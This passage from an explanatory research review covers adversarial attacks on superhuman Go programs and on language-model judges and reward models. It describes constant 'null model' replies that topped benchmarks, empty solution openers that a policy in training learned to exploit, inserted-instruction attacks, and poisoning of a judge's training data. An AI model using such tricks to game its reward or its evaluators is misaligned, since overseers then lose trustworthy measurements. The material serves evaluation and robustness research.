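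When restricted to a few bet sizes, the attack lost 0.54 big blinds per hand against a program that did not group its cards. A full best response with the same bet sizes would have won 0.09. With 56 options, the attack won 2.40, so the program looked strong in the restricted test because the attack was weak.

### A best response learned by training

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaces that rule with a neural network that learns from games against the victim. Because the victim's strategy is fixed, the attacker's task is like a single-player puzzle, and the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes moves that lead to wins more likely. The attacker also runs a tree search that uses the victim's own program to generate the victim's replies.

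The learned attack requires far more computation than local best response, the poker method. Each experiment used about 132 of Google's specialised AI chips. To check the results, the researchers first attacked simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. A player that acts at random in a poker variant with fixed bet sizes had an exact exploitability of 8,800 on their scale. The learned attack reached 7,960, and local best response reached 5,690.

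They also attacked a Go program based on AlphaZero's design. According to Wang and colleagues, their attacker won 90% of games when the program used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits. If each side plays black equally often, v is 0. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, these rates give average gains of 0.80 and 0.30. Both gains are lower bounds, so the drop may mean that search made the program less exploitable, or that the attacker learned a worse response to the version with search.

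A tester with only black-box access can train a model to imitate the victim's moves and search for attacks against that model. The resulting attack will usually be weaker, but its gain against the real victim is still a valid lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

Researchers now train models to attack reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during its training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes attacks on three top-scoring reward models. The attacker, a small language model, learns to write answers that the target scores highly but a second reward model does not. Disagreement between the two reward models is a proxy for a confirmed error, so the attacker is not rewarded for finding a blind spot that both share.

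In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), the attacker receives only the target reward model's score and may produce text that no person could read. A high score for gibberish is plainly wrong, so the tester doesn't need a second model to confirm the error. But a failure on gibberish reveals little about how the reward model handles the readable answers people care about.

### Ruling out a stronger opponent

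An attacker that wins 65% of its games may just be the better player. Testers can control for this by capping the computing power it uses in training and during play, since anyone can beat a program by training a similar one for longer or letting it search deeper. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A cap alone is not conclusive, because a more efficient training method could produce a stronger player with less computing power.

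They therefore also looked for a cycle, in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the attacker. No such cycle could exist if a single number measured each player's strength and the stronger player always won more often. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, constant paper gains 0.1 a game against the 40-30-30 player, who gains 0.1 against constant scissors, which always beats constant paper. In Go, the third players were human amateurs, who lose to the victim, KataGo, but beat the attacker.

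A blind spot can exist without a cycle. If the player exploiting it is strong, that player will also beat the third player. The tester then has to look for a common structure in the games the victim lost, and check whether the victim fails again in new positions that share it.

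## How trained adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and it played far better than any human. Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat it almost every time. Their first attack got KataGo to end games too early. They then added a rule that prevented this and repeated the training, which produced a second attack that captures large groups of stones KataGo rates as safe.

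### The rules the attacks depend on

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 × 19 board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

An eye is an empty area enclosed by a group. The opponent can never capture a group that has two separate eyes, because that would mean filling both at once. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it.

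A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before scoring, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. The experiments used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go that leaves a dead stone on the board unless an algorithm can prove it lies inside safe territory.

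### KataGo's network and search

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo's design. A single neural network takes the board position as input and produces two main outputs. The policy output assigns each legal move a probability of being a good one, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. People often call these the policy network and the value network, although they share most of their layers.

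KataGo's Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. On the way down the tree, it picks the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average value of the positions the search has visited after move c, and P(c) is the policy's probability for c. N is the total number of times the search has tried any move in this position, and N(c) is the number of times it has tried c. As in AlphaZero, moves with a higher policy probability get a larger bonus. When V is the same for every move, each gets visits roughly in proportion to its policy probability, so a move with a policy probability of 1% gets about 1% of the visits.

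KataGo's network learns from games the program plays against itself, starting from random play. It learns to predict which moves the search preferred and who won. It also predicts the final score and who owns each point, so training can trace its errors to specific parts of the board.

Wang and colleagues estimate that, without any search, KataGo's best network at the time played like a weak professional. With 512 visits per move, it was over 600 rating points above the top human, enough to win about 97% of games. They extrapolated these ratings through matches against other programs, assuming that one scale of strength covers every player, but their own attack is an exception.

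### Training against a fixed victim

In KataGo's self-play, one network plays both sides. Wang and colleagues instead had a new network, the adversary, play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained the adversary only on its own turns, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary also needed a different search, because an ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. The adversary's search uses the selection formula on its own turns, but on KataGo's turns it samples a move from KataGo's policy. Suppose a move sets a trap that wins unless KataGo finds the one correct reply, in which case it loses. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the policy gives that reply a probability of 10%, the adversary's search values the trap at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An ordinary search with enough visits would value it near −1.

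This model is exact only if KataGo plays without search. A second version of the method runs KataGo's full search on each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the compute required by KataGo's number of visits. The researchers therefore trained the adversary using the first version, with 600 visits per move.

A network that starts from random play will lose every game to KataGo, so it has no wins to learn from. KataGo's extra training targets help because even a lost game shows who ended up owning each point. The researchers also used a curriculum that started the adversary against an early, much weaker KataGo network. In the second attack, the adversary moved on to a stronger network whenever it won more than half its games. Once the adversary reached the strongest network, the curriculum raised KataGo's search in steps from 1 visit to 131,072. For most of these steps, the adversary had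 to win 75% of its games before moving on.

### The passing attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 processor). Training KataGo took at least 15,881, so the adversary used about 0.13% as much compute.

The adversary takes one corner and leaves scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger. A human would consider those stones dead and KataGo to be winning easily. KataGo passes, then the adversary passes too, which ends the game with the dead stones still on the board. Empty areas that touch stones of both colours count for neither player, so KataGo gets almost nothing for its large territory, and the adversary's corner counts in full.

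In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an untrained program that placed stones at random and passed whenever a pass would win. The newer network resisted random play but lost 45% of its games as Black to a program that played random moves around the edge.

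A small amount of search stops the passing attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. When the adversary modeled KataGo's search exactly, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. KataGo can find the loss by searching one move beyond its own pass, because the adversary's pass then ends the game and gives an exact score.

### Is the passing attack only a scoring trick?

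One objection is that KataGo had won these games by any human standard and lost them on a technicality, because it followed human custom by passing and the researchers chose rules that penalized it for doing so.

Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off all of KataGo's optional features for human-style play. The network also receives the rules as input, and it had trained on them at least as often as on any other rule set. KataGo's developer estimated that these rules made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% or 20% counting minor variations. KataGo's predictions were therefore badly wrong even under rules it had trained on.

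In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, Cohen describes the mistake as the program playing by Japanese scoring, in which players remove dead stones by agreement, even though it was trained only on Chinese scoring. KataGo was in fact trained on varied scoring rules, which could explain the mix-up. Cohen proposes checking who wins if the opponent passes in reply.

The passing attack exposes a blind spot, since the failures share a describable structure and KataGo's value estimates are wrong throughout. But it reveals little about how well KataGo understands positions on the board, and anyone who cares only about Go as humans play it can reasonably ignore the attack.

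### The rule against early passing

The researchers blocked the attack with a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory that is provably its own. The passing adversary then lost all 1,600 evaluation games. The rule hardly changed KataGo's general strength. At 2,048 visits each, the version with the rule won 461 of 1,000 games against the version without it.

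The rule introduced a new weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones. KataGo should often pass in these positions, but the rule forces it to play and lose the group. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, and it beat KataGo when the rule was in force but not when it was removed.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained an adversary against KataGo with the passing rule, and this one wins by capturing stones. It starts a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. If the ring has too few liberties and no second eye, the adversary can capture all of it.

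In one game, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits and estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10. White started the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement around move 74. Black could still have saved its ring of stones and won by a huge margin until White played move 189. Someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving moves, but KataGo played elsewhere and lost.

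This adversary beat KataGo with or without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

The fall from 97.3% is clear, but 50 games are too few to show whether the rates in the last two rows really differ. The true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91% at one million visits and from 58% to 84% at ten million. KataGo also ran many search threads in parallel in those games, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits.

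At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout, and more visits did not help. Its network is also much smaller than KataGo's and uses about 1/48 as much computation per position.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Most of this was used in the late stages of the curriculum, when KataGo searched heavily. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

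The win rates at high visit counts probably understate the weakness. In five of the nine games the adversary lost at one million visits, it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake because its search modelled KataGo as playing without search. With the more exact model, the adversary found the right move in all five positions, though it needed to simulate only 10 of KataGo's visits in one position and 100,000 in another. If it had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92%.

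### Why KataGo stays confident until the end

In games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. In one game it swung back and forth for about 25 moves before settling on a loss.

KataGo's design may explain why the collapse comes so late. The value network rates the ring as safe, so every line that stops before the capture returns a high value. Only lines that include the capture return an accurate one, and the search rarely plays them out if the policy network also treats the ring as safe.

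Suppose the capture takes four moves by the attacker, and KataGo's policy gives each of them a probability of 1%. While all moves look equally good, only about one visit in 100 million follows the attack to its end, compared with one in 10,000 if the capture takes two moves. This hypothetical example shows how the same search can find a capture two attacker moves away but miss one four moves away.

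About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was winning by capturing large groups that KataGo could have saved almost until the last move. These attacks worked against KataGo without search but almost never worked when it searched with 4,096 visits. Later in training, the adversary set up rings that were already impossible to save several moves before the capture, and it then began to beat versions of KataGo that searched more.

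To measure how much search KataGo needed, an expert player on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo then searched these positions again with larger budgets:

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
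| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Starting from fixed positions rules out the possibility that win rates fell because KataGo builds fewer rings when it searches more. However, these games came from an older adversary whose curriculum had stopped at 256 visits. The final adversary's traps were longer. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 of the lower-search games.

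The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits and gave it one billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. These positions were harder than average, since KataGo had already failed in them with a million visits, but a billion is about 100 times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

### Other programs, experts and amateurs

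Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these programs. The adversary's search also used the wrong model of its opponent, because it still predicted KataGo's replies.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the online server KGS. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead big enough for a human professional to beat anyone. He used the same method to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Others have since used it against more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

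The human wins are stronger evidence of a shared blind spot than the adversary's own results against other programs, because they show that the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or a model of the victim's replies. A person can learn it from a description. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives one, and says that the attacker can often ignore the program's moves.

The adversary is a poor player. A co-author who was a Go novice beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The researchers let the public play it on KGS for a month, and over more than 2,300 games it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It may have lost some games because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, but the researchers doubt that a better model would have made much difference.

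### Three explanations

The first explanation is that KataGo doesn't search enough. Its results improve with more visits, and an unlimited search would solve every losing position. Cohen argues, however, that KataGo has no way to use the results of local calculation when it judges the whole board. In a race to capture, a human can count each group's liberties and compare the totals. A search has to play out the moves, and eight liberties can be filled in 8! = 40,320 different orders.

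KataGo's tendency to misjudge rings in particular starts in its network, so the size of its search cannot explain it. Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a gap in it. In two of these pairs, they changed the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, which left the best moves, the liberty counts and the safety of each group the same. Many versions of KataGo's network still gave the two boards very different values without any search.

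The second explanation, from KataGo's developer David Wu, is that the network overcounts the liberties of groups that form a ring. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. The network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties to it. This works if the group branches like a tree, because the total never returns to a stone it has already passed. In a ring, the total can go round again and add the same liberties more than once. A ring with 3 liberties would count as having 6 after a second lap and 9 after a third, so the network would rate it as very safe.

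Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activations on complete and broken rings. Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 differed across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels also stood out, but less strongly, when the ring was safe. Changing a stone when the ring was already broken did not affect them. Training KataGo on positions from the attack also changed these channels.

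This supports the idea that the network reacts to the ring shape itself, and it gives researchers a place to look for the fault, but it does not show that the network counts liberties twice. The study used only a few positions and did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation improved. The researchers think the fault may begin in earlier layers.

KataGo receives liberty counts as part of its input, so any double counting probably affects its estimate of a group's future safety rather than its current number of liberties. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* points out that KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group, so the double-counting theory may be incomplete.

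The third explanation is that self-play never trained KataGo to evaluate rings correctly. Large rings are rare in normal games. Both sides use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack it. The ring then survives, which appears to confirm the rating. The lead author, Tony Wang, mentions that some researchers who study multi-agent learning consider this kind of failure well known.

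Some evidence supports this explanation. After KataGo's developer started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings, the original adversary almost stopped winning, but it began winning again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues found that a program with a transformer in place of the convolutional network was also vulnerable, and they named self-play as a likely remaining cause.

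The second and third explanations are compatible. Self-play could explain why nothing corrected the error, while a faulty way of passing information around a ring could explain why the error takes this form. The transformer result suggests that the weakness does not depend on convolution. But that program also learned through self-play, so the result cannot show whether the fault lies in self-play or in deep learning more generally.

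## Language models as judges

Developers use language models as judges to rank models on leaderboards, to decide whether an attack on a model succeeded, and to supply the reward when they train a model. The judge's mistakes pass directly into the ranking, the reported success rate or the training. Most of the work these judges grade has no equivalent of the final score in Go, which eventually exposes a wrong evaluation.

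### What a judge reads and returns

A judge reads a single block of text that contains instructions, the task, the work to grade and often a rubric (the grading criteria). The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three formats. In pointwise or absolute grading, the judge scores one answer, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers, and in listwise grading, it ranks three or more. Some judges also get a reference answer and only have to decide whether the submitted answer matches it.

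Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, broke nine common judge prompts into their components. Five of the prompts give criteria, two ask for an explanation, and only one tells the judge to work out its own answer first. Most of these judges therefore grade a task without being told to solve it. A judge of this basic kind also has no tools, so it can't run code or open a source. Each omission leads to one of the four causes of blind spots:

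| What the judge usually does not do | Cause | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Write out intermediate steps before its verdict | The answer lies beyond what one pass can compute | It accepts a long calculation with a slip in the middle |
| Return to the one step that matters in a long record | The budget goes to the wrong place | It overlooks one wrong action among a hundred |
| Separate substance from style, or the work from the instructions around it | The evaluator misrepresents the input | It takes a confident opening for a solution |
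| Run code, open sources or see the actions behind a reply | Nobody checks the property | It passes a program that crashes |

### Standing biases and selected errors

Some biases affect a judge's verdicts even when nobody tries to exploit them. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) cites earlier studies of judges that favour an answer because of its position or length, or because they wrote it themselves. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar bias towards models trained on the judge's output or otherwise related to it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes one study in which judges put completeness, politeness and formatting ahead of factual correctness, and another in which an added apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

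A tester can measure a judge's consistent bias on an ordinary sample and often correct for it. For example, if a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the tester can run every comparison in both orders, so that each answer wins half the time on average. Benchmark designers also adjust win rates statistically for answer length.

These corrections do not cover errors that an optimiser selects. A person or a training run can try many answers and keep the ones the judge scores highest, which, by the selection formula, collects errors too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Standing biases and these rare errors can interact, because a bias gives the optimiser a direction to search in.

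### A constant reply that topped the leaderboards

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", which return the same text whatever the question, to three benchmarks that used a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 tasks) and Arena-Hard-Auto (500 tasks) compare each answer with one from a reference model, while MT-Bench (80 tasks) scores each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers could query the judge but designed the replies without using the benchmark questions.

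Replies that simply praised themselves or asked to win had a win rate below 1% on AlpacaEval. Replies that confused the judge about which text was the submission did far better, and an automated search improved them further:

| Benchmark | Before the search | After the search | Best verified real model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
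| AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A human grader would never have preferred these replies, since they answered none of the questions. The length adjustment, which is meant to stop long answers from winning unfairly, raised the cheating replies' win rate because they were short. These figures are historical because they come from one old judge and its prompts.

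### Replies with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across a similar failure while training a model by reinforcement learning, without intending to attack its judge. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution and returned yes or no. The training collapsed when the model began producing short phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The judge kept marking these as correct, so the training kept rewarding them.

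The researchers then tested ten replies without content, such as punctuation marks and generic openings, on five sets of reasoning questions. Any acceptance of such a reply is an error. They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average | Worst single reply and question set | Agreement with people on ordinary answers |
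|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted more than four times as many empty replies. A developer who checked only agreement on ordinary answers would have considered the two judges nearly equal.

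The rates also depend on the question set. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty replies on a general question set and 28.2% on competition mathematics. OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.4% on the same competition problems but 17.6% on grade-school arithmetic.

Removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's error rate as a judge of grade-school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, the error rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge does not need the question to match two numbers, and including it evidently interfered with the comparison. Extra context can therefore make a judge less accurate, although the judge of the second-floor reply failed because it lacked the retrieved passages.

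Zhao and colleagues also retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding 20,000 examples of opening sentences that solve nothing. The retrained model accepted the ten test replies 0.1% of the time, and its agreement with people was 0.90. None of the test replies had appeared in its training data, but the training examples closely resembled them. The researchers leave for future work the problem of misleading phrases at the end of an answer.

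### Fifteen attacks on the same judges

Li and colleagues used a framework called RobustJudge to test attacks on language model judges. A language model wrote a poor answer to each task, and the researchers checked by hand that it was poor. They then altered it using 15 attacks. Eight followed fixed patterns and seven used automated search. In pairwise grading, an attack succeeded when the judge chose the poor answer over a reference answer. In pointwise grading, it succeeded when the score rose by more than the text's measured quality did.

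The strongest attack combined several kinds of inserted instruction. On translation tasks, it succeeded in 94.55% of pointwise cases and 51.06% of pairwise cases. A pointwise attack counts as a success if it raises the score even slightly, or if it makes the text worse and the score stays the same. Pairwise success requires the judge to choose wrongly, and includes any mistakes the judge would have made without an attack. A judge picking at random would choose wrongly about half the time.

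Other evidence suggests that pairwise grading is harder to manipulate. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which short phrases inflated absolute scores much more easily than they changed comparisons. Li and colleagues found that the judge picked an attacked answer less often when it had more candidates to choose from. Part of that drop is due to chance, since a random choice picks a given answer half the time from two candidates and a tenth of the time from ten.

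Averaged over three attacks and four judges, pairwise attacks succeeded 74.0% of the time on summaries of code but only about 30% on logic, mathematics and factual recall. A summary can be good in many ways, so the judge has fewer clear reasons to reject a bad one. Success rates also varied by judge, ranging from 6.8% to 60.0% on mathematics.

The wording of the judge's prompt mattered just as much, and the same change could protect one judge while exposing another. Under one attack, switching from a plain prompt to a more detailed one raised the success rate against Mistral-7B from 37.5% to 96.25% but lowered it against Llama-3.1-8B from 6.67% to zero. Li and colleagues searched for a better prompt using a third judge, OpenChat. The prompt they found helped Mistral-7B considerably, but OpenChat itself did worse with it, on average, than with the detailed prompt.

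The researchers also tried Alibaba Cloud's commercial judge, where standard attacks changed the scores only slightly. They then added irrelevant text of varying length to one flawed answer they had already optimised against the judge. Its average score across the criteria ranged from about 3 to 8 out of 10, although the flawed part stayed the same. This test used a single answer, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

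*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review by Al Masoud and colleagues, screened 863 works and kept 45, of which only eight attack a judge directly. Six of these, including the studies by Zhao and Li, manipulate the input to a finished judge. The other two interfere earlier. In one, corrupting 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. In the other, small edits to a rubric cut accuracy on harmlessness judgments by up to 27.9%, though the judge still did well on its usual benchmark. The eight studies define success differently, so their success rates can't be used to rank the attacks.

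### When the judge counts successful attacks

Safety researchers use judges to decide whether an attack made a model comply with a harmful request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests such judges against 6,642 human labels. The study used 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, to attack four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The five attack methods ranged from repeated direct requests to automated searches.

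A judge called StrongREJECT scored every output, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. The labels record whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

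The study examines three distribution shifts, or differences between the text developers use to validate a judge and the text it evaluates in attack experiments. Attacks can distort the wording of an output, each model writes in its own style, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others.

The study compared attacks and models using 2,746 outputs, split evenly between harmful and harmless for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Four other judges often did little better. On outputs from direct requests, HarmBench's judge was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Accuracy also varied by type of harm and by individual request.

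Moving the threshold for "harmful" would not have fixed this. The AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one. For the judge JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks, where 0.5 is chance.

The title overstates the result as a description of judges in general. People labelled only the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the sample leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose an attack produces 900 plain refusals and 100 ambiguous outputs. A judge that gets every refusal right and 54 of the ambiguous outputs is 95.4% accurate overall. A judge can therefore be highly accurate in validation and near chance on this sample. The sample also misses any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT did not flag.

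Still, a reported attack success rate is based on flagged outputs. The paper counts 1,437 of them as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, which match the counts only if swapped. It also reports fewer outputs at each higher rating from 1 to 5, which supports the counts. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the outputs StrongREJECT flagged were harmless.

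### How drawing many candidates inflates success

An attack usually counts as successful on a request if the judge flags any of its outputs. One method in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. With that many attempts, even a judge that rarely flags harmless outputs is likely to report a success when the model never complied.

To correct for false positives, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it. Optimising the attacks for longer also did not consistently produce outputs that people judged more harmful.

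The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged output has a 20% chance of being harmful, ten independent ones have an 89% chance of including at least one that is. But flags on the same request are rarely independent, so the actual gain is smaller.

### Long records of agents' work

Agents are language models that act through software tools, and their records contain dozens or hundreds of steps. A judge that sees only the final reply cannot detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged, but its results can make it appear to. Mohammadi showed this with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled each case correctly, and a program then inserted a single fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The test set had 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

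Four of the six fault types left the reply to the customer unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the clean versions of the same runs equally often, because the text was identical. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other and calls the difference paired discrimination, which was zero for these faults.

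When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. When it saw the steps but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination was 0.69 instead of 1. It also did not check the reply reliably. Of four invented promises that the program added to replies, it flagged one every time and the other three in only one of 42 cases. The correct runs had only six steps, so these failures came from what the judge saw and was told to check, not from length.

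Lù and colleagues tested much longer records. People recorded themselves carrying out 166 hours of computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps per task. Each recording had a counterpart made for a slightly different instruction, so swapping the two instructions produced a plausible record of the wrong task. In one example, the instruction specified a triangle in a logo and the recording showed a pentagon, but everything after that looked right.

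The researchers gave some judges the whole record at once and let others look through it with tools. The figures below are balanced accuracy on 528 hard tasks, where 50% is chance:

| Judge | Whole record at once | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

Tools let a judge focus its limited resources on the step that matters, but only if it can find that step. GPT-5.5 did better with tools, while the two open models did worse. The judges also made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.5 with tools rejected 90.0% of the mismatched records but also 28.2% of the valid ones. Qwen without tools accepted 93.8% of the valid records but also 38.5% of the mismatched ones. Accepting that many mismatched records would be a serious problem in a filter for training data.

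This set contains only hard tasks. Three other models each gave eight verdicts on every task, and a task counted as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. The best judge reached 96.0% accuracy on the easier tasks.

Length alone has mixed effects. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that, on the longest quarter of agents' records, judges' ability to locate the first error declined more than their ability to rate individual steps. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists two weaknesses specific to such records: judges prefer the longer record and fail to notice wrong values passed to a tool.

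In *ObjexMT* (2025), by contrast, models had to identify the hidden aim of a conversation, and their accuracy rose from 0.33 on the shortest quarter of transcripts to 0.81 on the longest. A longer conversation contains more clues to its aim, but a single error in it is also easier to miss.

### Stronger judges, written reasoning and panels

Zhao and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 judges were not steadily more robust to empty replies. The smallest model accepted the fewest empty replies but barely agreed with people on ordinary answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced robustness and agreement with people, while those with 32 and 72 billion made more false acceptances.

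In other studies, stronger judges did better. Al Masoud and colleagues cite a study in which inserted instructions succeeded 50–68% of the time against open models and 27–44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In RobustJudge, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time by the lenient pointwise measure, but they inflated its scores by an average of only about 1.2 points out of 10 after allowing for changes in quality, compared with 2.6 points for gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model. A stronger judge can therefore limit how much an attack inflates scores, even when the attack still succeeds, though most of these models date from 2023 to 2025.

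Written reasoning also has uneven effects. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts. The rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty replies fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on general questions but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on grade-school arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B's average rate across all five question sets rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The researchers introduced reasoning and voting together, so the effect of each cannot be determined from these figures.

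Panels help when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when they err independently, but only 80% of the time when they all err on the same inputs. Repeated verdicts from one model are especially likely to share errors. When Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts from the same step-checking judge, the share of faults caught fell from 85.7% to 84.3%.

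*A Coin Flip for Safety* measures agreement among different judges as

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of judges that call an output harmful. With four judges, S is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for a tie. On several kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

The study also measured each judge's accuracy on outputs that all the other judges had misjudged. Three of the four judges did worse on these outputs than they did overall, with accuracy falling from 54% to 17%, from 59% to 30% and from 51% to 23%. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same, so the judges evidently tend to misjudge the same outputs.

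Shared errors matter less when the goal is only to rank systems. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, three judges agreed with one another on 94.1% of items. All three were slightly more lenient than human graders but ranked the agents in the same order. Being equally lenient toward every agent doesn't change the ranking, but an agent trained against one of these judges could learn to get more lenient scores than the others.

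## Benchmark scorers that check too little
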